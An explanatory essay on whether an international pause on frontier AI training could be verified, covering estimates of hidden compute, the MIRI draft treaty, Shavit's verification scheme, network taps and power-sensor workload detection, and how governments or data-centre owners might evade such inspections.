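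*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China jointly controlling the supply of chips and delaying superintelligence until 2040. Readers discussing a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quoted the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence, without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides are competent, China at hiding chips and the United States at carrying out the plan.

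The group's median estimate of how much computing power a government could hide was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One member said this figure did not yet account for detection, and it does not give the odds of catching a project of a particular size. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. No one has tested the estimate against a real attempt, so it is best read as an informed guess.

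A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. The median hidden stock is about 50 times the size of the cluster in the worked example because the scenario includes far more chips than exist today. If the same percentages applied to the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted, a government could hide roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of them, and 29,000 would be near the bottom of that range.

The group is fairly relaxed about a secret project because, in the scenario, legal AI development continues under supervision with vastly more compute, which keeps any cheater behind. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a contributor to the scenario, says that the two governments could account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a project using the remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Hinton, however, was talking about a halt, during which even a slow secret project could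 overtake competitors who had stopped.

### Scattered chips and portable ideas

A developer can spread its chips across several sites. Training normally needs very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, but researchers have been finding ways to exchange less. *Import AI 398* (Clark, February 2025) described a Google DeepMind method that made training across distant data centres about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Such methods make satellite detection less effective, since several unremarkable sites could share a training run that would otherwise need one conspicuous site. They do not reduce the total number of chips needed, which is a good reason to put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings.

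Research poses a different problem, because a better training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and some small experiments. A good enough idea in AI reduces the number of chips needed, whereas even the best bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. A handful of people could find the ninefold reduction in the worked example. Hinton's claim is most persuasive here, and *Introducing Plan A* concedes the point for the longer term. It says that an agreement between countries that do not trust each other becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous system on a university department's hardware.

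### A treaty designed around the problem

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, drafted a treaty that tries to deal with all of these difficulties. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

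The ban starts at training runs a hundredth the size of the worked example, which is below what some existing models used, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and because better methods will keep producing more capable models from the same amount of compute. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

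A low limit covers more of the dangerous work but is much harder to monitor from outside. Under the worked example's assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts, which would be very difficult to hide. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which satellites are unlikely to detect.

The draft therefore relies on gathering chips at monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. Sixteen such chips running continuously would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, while police and intelligence agencies searched for existing ones using sales records, power data, informants and challenge inspections. If tracking new chips worked, the search would be a single large effort at the start, because a hidden stock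 could not grow afterwards. The search would still have to find clusters far smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection starts to fail, so small-scale cheating would be illegal and risky but could still go undetected.

Distributed training also threatens the 16-chip rule, since many small clusters could in principle train a model together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the rule's drafters assumed ordinary internet connections were too slow for this, and re-examines that assumption.

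The draft also restricts research that would advance frontier AI or make the treaty harder to verify. Without these restrictions, better algorithms would gradually make any cap on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and point to the limits that governments already place on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But outsiders would find this part of the treaty the hardest to check, and it would apply to a field with far more people than bomb design ever had.

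Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Monitoring might also expose sensitive information. They think that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

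## Whether known data centres could be checked without exposing secrets

Inspectors could in principle check compliance with some rules on AI training without seeing a company's models, code or data. Researchers have published several designs and tested a few of the parts, mostly on single chips, but the tools are not ready for a large data centre whose owner is trying to cheat. Hinton objected in 2025 that monitoring means access to every server and that owners will refuse it. His objection therefore describes today's methods fairly well, but it is much less convincing as a claim that monitoring will never be possible.

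### What an inspector would check

An inspector can only check a rule about something measurable, so a ban on "dangerous AI" is too vague. If the rule is a limit on training compute, an inspector with a reliable record of what the chips did can add up the operations and compare the total with the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of other measurable rules, such as requiring a model to score below an agreed level on a test of a particular risk.

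Advocates of verification accept that no technical line separates harmful AI from peaceful AI. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, found "no easily-observable difference" between training a harmful model and training a beneficial one. The level of uranium enrichment is good evidence of what a government intends, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent and a bomb needs far more. The size of a training run is weaker evidence, since the same run could produce a model that helps design medicines, pathogens or both.

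The total can also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A little extra training in reasoning made o1 much better at difficult science and mathematics questions, whereas spending the same compute on more of GPT-4o's original training would have made almost no difference. A developer could therefore make a large advance while staying under a compute limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a limit to identify models for closer scrutiny, and updating it as methods improve.

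These are good reasons to doubt that a compute limit would prevent the right things, but they don't support Hinton's claim that nobody could check whether it was being followed.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit published the first detailed plan for checking such a limit in March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton's *New York Times* interview.

1. Each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and stores a hash of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
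2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their hashes. For each one, the developer has to show which point in which training run produced it.
4. Inspectors pick segments of the training record at random and have a computer run them again. Starting from one saved copy of the model, the computer should arrive very close to the next. If the developer has invented the record, it should end up somewhere else.
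5. Once the record has passed these tests, inspectors use it to check whether the run broke the rule.

To address the fear that an inspector would see everything, Shavit proposes doing the second run on a cluster of chips that both sides trust. The developer's files go into the cluster, and the inspector learns only whether the results match.

Sampling keeps the work manageable, as it does with cans of plutonium. If a share p of the segments break the rule and every check is reliable, the chance that k random checks catch at least one of them is:

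1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1 per cent of segments break the rule, 30 checks have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance. These chances don't depend on the data centre's size, so inspectors could check a very large site with a few hundred re-runs.

However, 1 per cent of a data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier for a secret training run. That is more than three times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that inspectors would need about 3,200 checks for a 96 per cent chance of catching someone who misreported only 0.1 per cent of records.

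The calculation also assumes that a check never misses a false segment. If checks missed half of the false segments they examined, the chance of success with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. A cheat who found an easy way to forge records that always pass might do more damage. Shavit left open how to prevent this and how to stop owners from tampering with the software that takes the snapshots. The scheme also fails if the owner has undeclared chips elsewhere.

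The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The United States and China would each have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in the cluster's chips, software or building, and then send the cluster copies of their most valuable models.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

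Later designs are meant to depend less on any one piece of trusted equipment. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation without the others. The layers cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller research would not be checked.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
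| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
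| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Encouragingly, they outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but much work remains before equipment is shown to withstand an attack by a hostile intelligence service.

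In a 2025 report published at Oxford, Harack and colleagues propose doing the checks with narrow-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides verify. They think this would be possible within a few years of serious effort. One of their ideas is a "digital perimeter" that records the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. Cankaya and colleagues have since worked out in detail how a device at that boundary might operate.

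Their device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It calculates a hash of each piece of data that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and reports whether the result agrees with the owner's declaration. The owner cannot change the data undetected, because altered data would give a different hash.

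The device does not require the two sides to trust the same chip. A passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device also rewrites small details of the outgoing traffic, such as its exact timing, because a cheat could hide a message in them.

This design aims to stop an owner from sending a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not stop the owner from training one. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for anyone carrying out a disk or installing a hidden transmitter. Repeating the computation is also difficult because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same answer twice, and a cheat could hide information in the small differences.

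A simpler approach is to make training impractical while still allowing inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the constant updates that a large training run needs. An inspector would need to check the cables and switches but not the code. This would work less well against newer training methods, such as the Google DeepMind one mentioned earlier, because they need much less communication.

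*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* goes further, proposing among other things that data centres wipe their chips' memory every few minutes, before anyone can save a partly trained model. The post's guess is that new algorithms to get around such restrictions would take at least a year to develop, unless AI greatly speeds up the research. That might be long enough for better equipment to arrive, but a treaty between rivals would depend on the guess being right.

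### What engineers have built and tested

Some security features are already common in commercial chips. Nvidia's "Confidential Computing", for example, can run a program while hiding its data from the machine's operator. Companies bought these features to protect themselves from hackers, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a government with physical access.

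Physical sensors have produced the most concrete results. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that they had clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded five-second samples while the chip trained 17 different models, ran them for inference or did something unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished the three kinds of work from the pattern of electric current alone with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

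Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to fool the software with four methods of disguising training. These slowed the training by between 28 and 69 per cent, a considerable drawback for a cheat. Tested on each disguise after being trained on the others, the software detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small part of the model. The software detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule aimed at those updates, which raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. They could add the rule because they knew what the disguise was, which an inspector might not.

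In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on 24 November 2026, Kimpson taught software to recognise permitted work on one H200 GPU and raise an alarm at anything else. This avoided the need to predict every way of disguising forbidden work. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The software detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

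This is a strong result, but the experiment was small. It used one chip, a tiny model and no opponent who adapted to the detector. Scaling it up would not be straightforward. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They might be able to ignore most of these, since a large training run should set off many monitors at once, but Kimpson's experiment could not test that.

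Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the monitor. The inspector must first record examples of permitted work on the owner's chip, and the owner can secretly run training during the recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training (90 seconds) to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level (about half an hour) was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. Inspectors would need to supervise the initial recording very closely, which would again require some of the access that owners might refuse.

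Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the company's prototype, FlashProve, which uses cryptographic proofs instead of sensors to show that a particular answer came from a particular model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be one of the tools for checking limits on the pace of AI development. Generating them adds an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, but proving a random sample of one answer in a thousand would reduce the overhead to about 7 to 10 per cent. Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the computing in the building, because a proof that one answer is genuine does not rule out a secret training run on other chips.

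Network taps for this purpose are less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues published a specification in June 2026 and estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unanswered questions about taps on the much faster connections between chips, including whether the light would still be strong enough after a splitter divided it and whether manufacturers could make enough of the equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps, random sampling and isolated computers for the re-runs, and keeps cryptographic proofs as a possible replacement if they become practical.

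Few people are working on this. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in *TIME* in August, described a "small group of engineers". A May workshop on how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

### The dispute over feasibility

Interest in these tools grew in 2026 as more people inside AI companies began to think they might need to slow down. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (figure from Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatures are some evidence against Hinton's prediction of refusal, although employees do not decide whom their company lets in. In November the AI Futures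 Project proposed audited compute reports, which could start before the new hardware is ready, but auditors would rely heavily on what the company supplied.

Sceptics can point to the time this will take. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development, and nuclear inspection took decades to mature. They remained hopeful because greater access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. However, the methods that are ready now tend to require intrusive access, close to the kind Hinton expects owners to refuse, and more discreet methods still need work.

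Trust is a problem even when both sides want an agreement. A government could build a flaw into a chip during design or manufacture that no software update could repair. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique good enough to rule this out against a highly capable opponent. Their design avoids shared chips for that reason, but each side would still have to trust the guards, cameras and secure buildings.

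Inspectors' sensors could also enable espionage. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from AI chips to recover the structure and parameters of models, so an inspector's power sensor might be used to steal a model. A less precise sensor could reduce the risk, since Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements. Someone would still have to show that the remaining data was safe to give to a rival government.

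If governments wanted a halt before any of these problems were solved, they could switch the data centres off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean doing this and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let governments turn the data centres back on. Checking that a building uses almost no electricity reveals nothing about the models inside it, so secrecy is mainly an obstacle for governments that want to stop training but keep using AI. Most would want both because AI is useful, as Hinton points out, and this makes monitoring harder.

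The political obstacle is at least as large. Cankaya and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which Vice-President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to check compliance. On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville) still wrote about a treaty to pause training as something that might happen.
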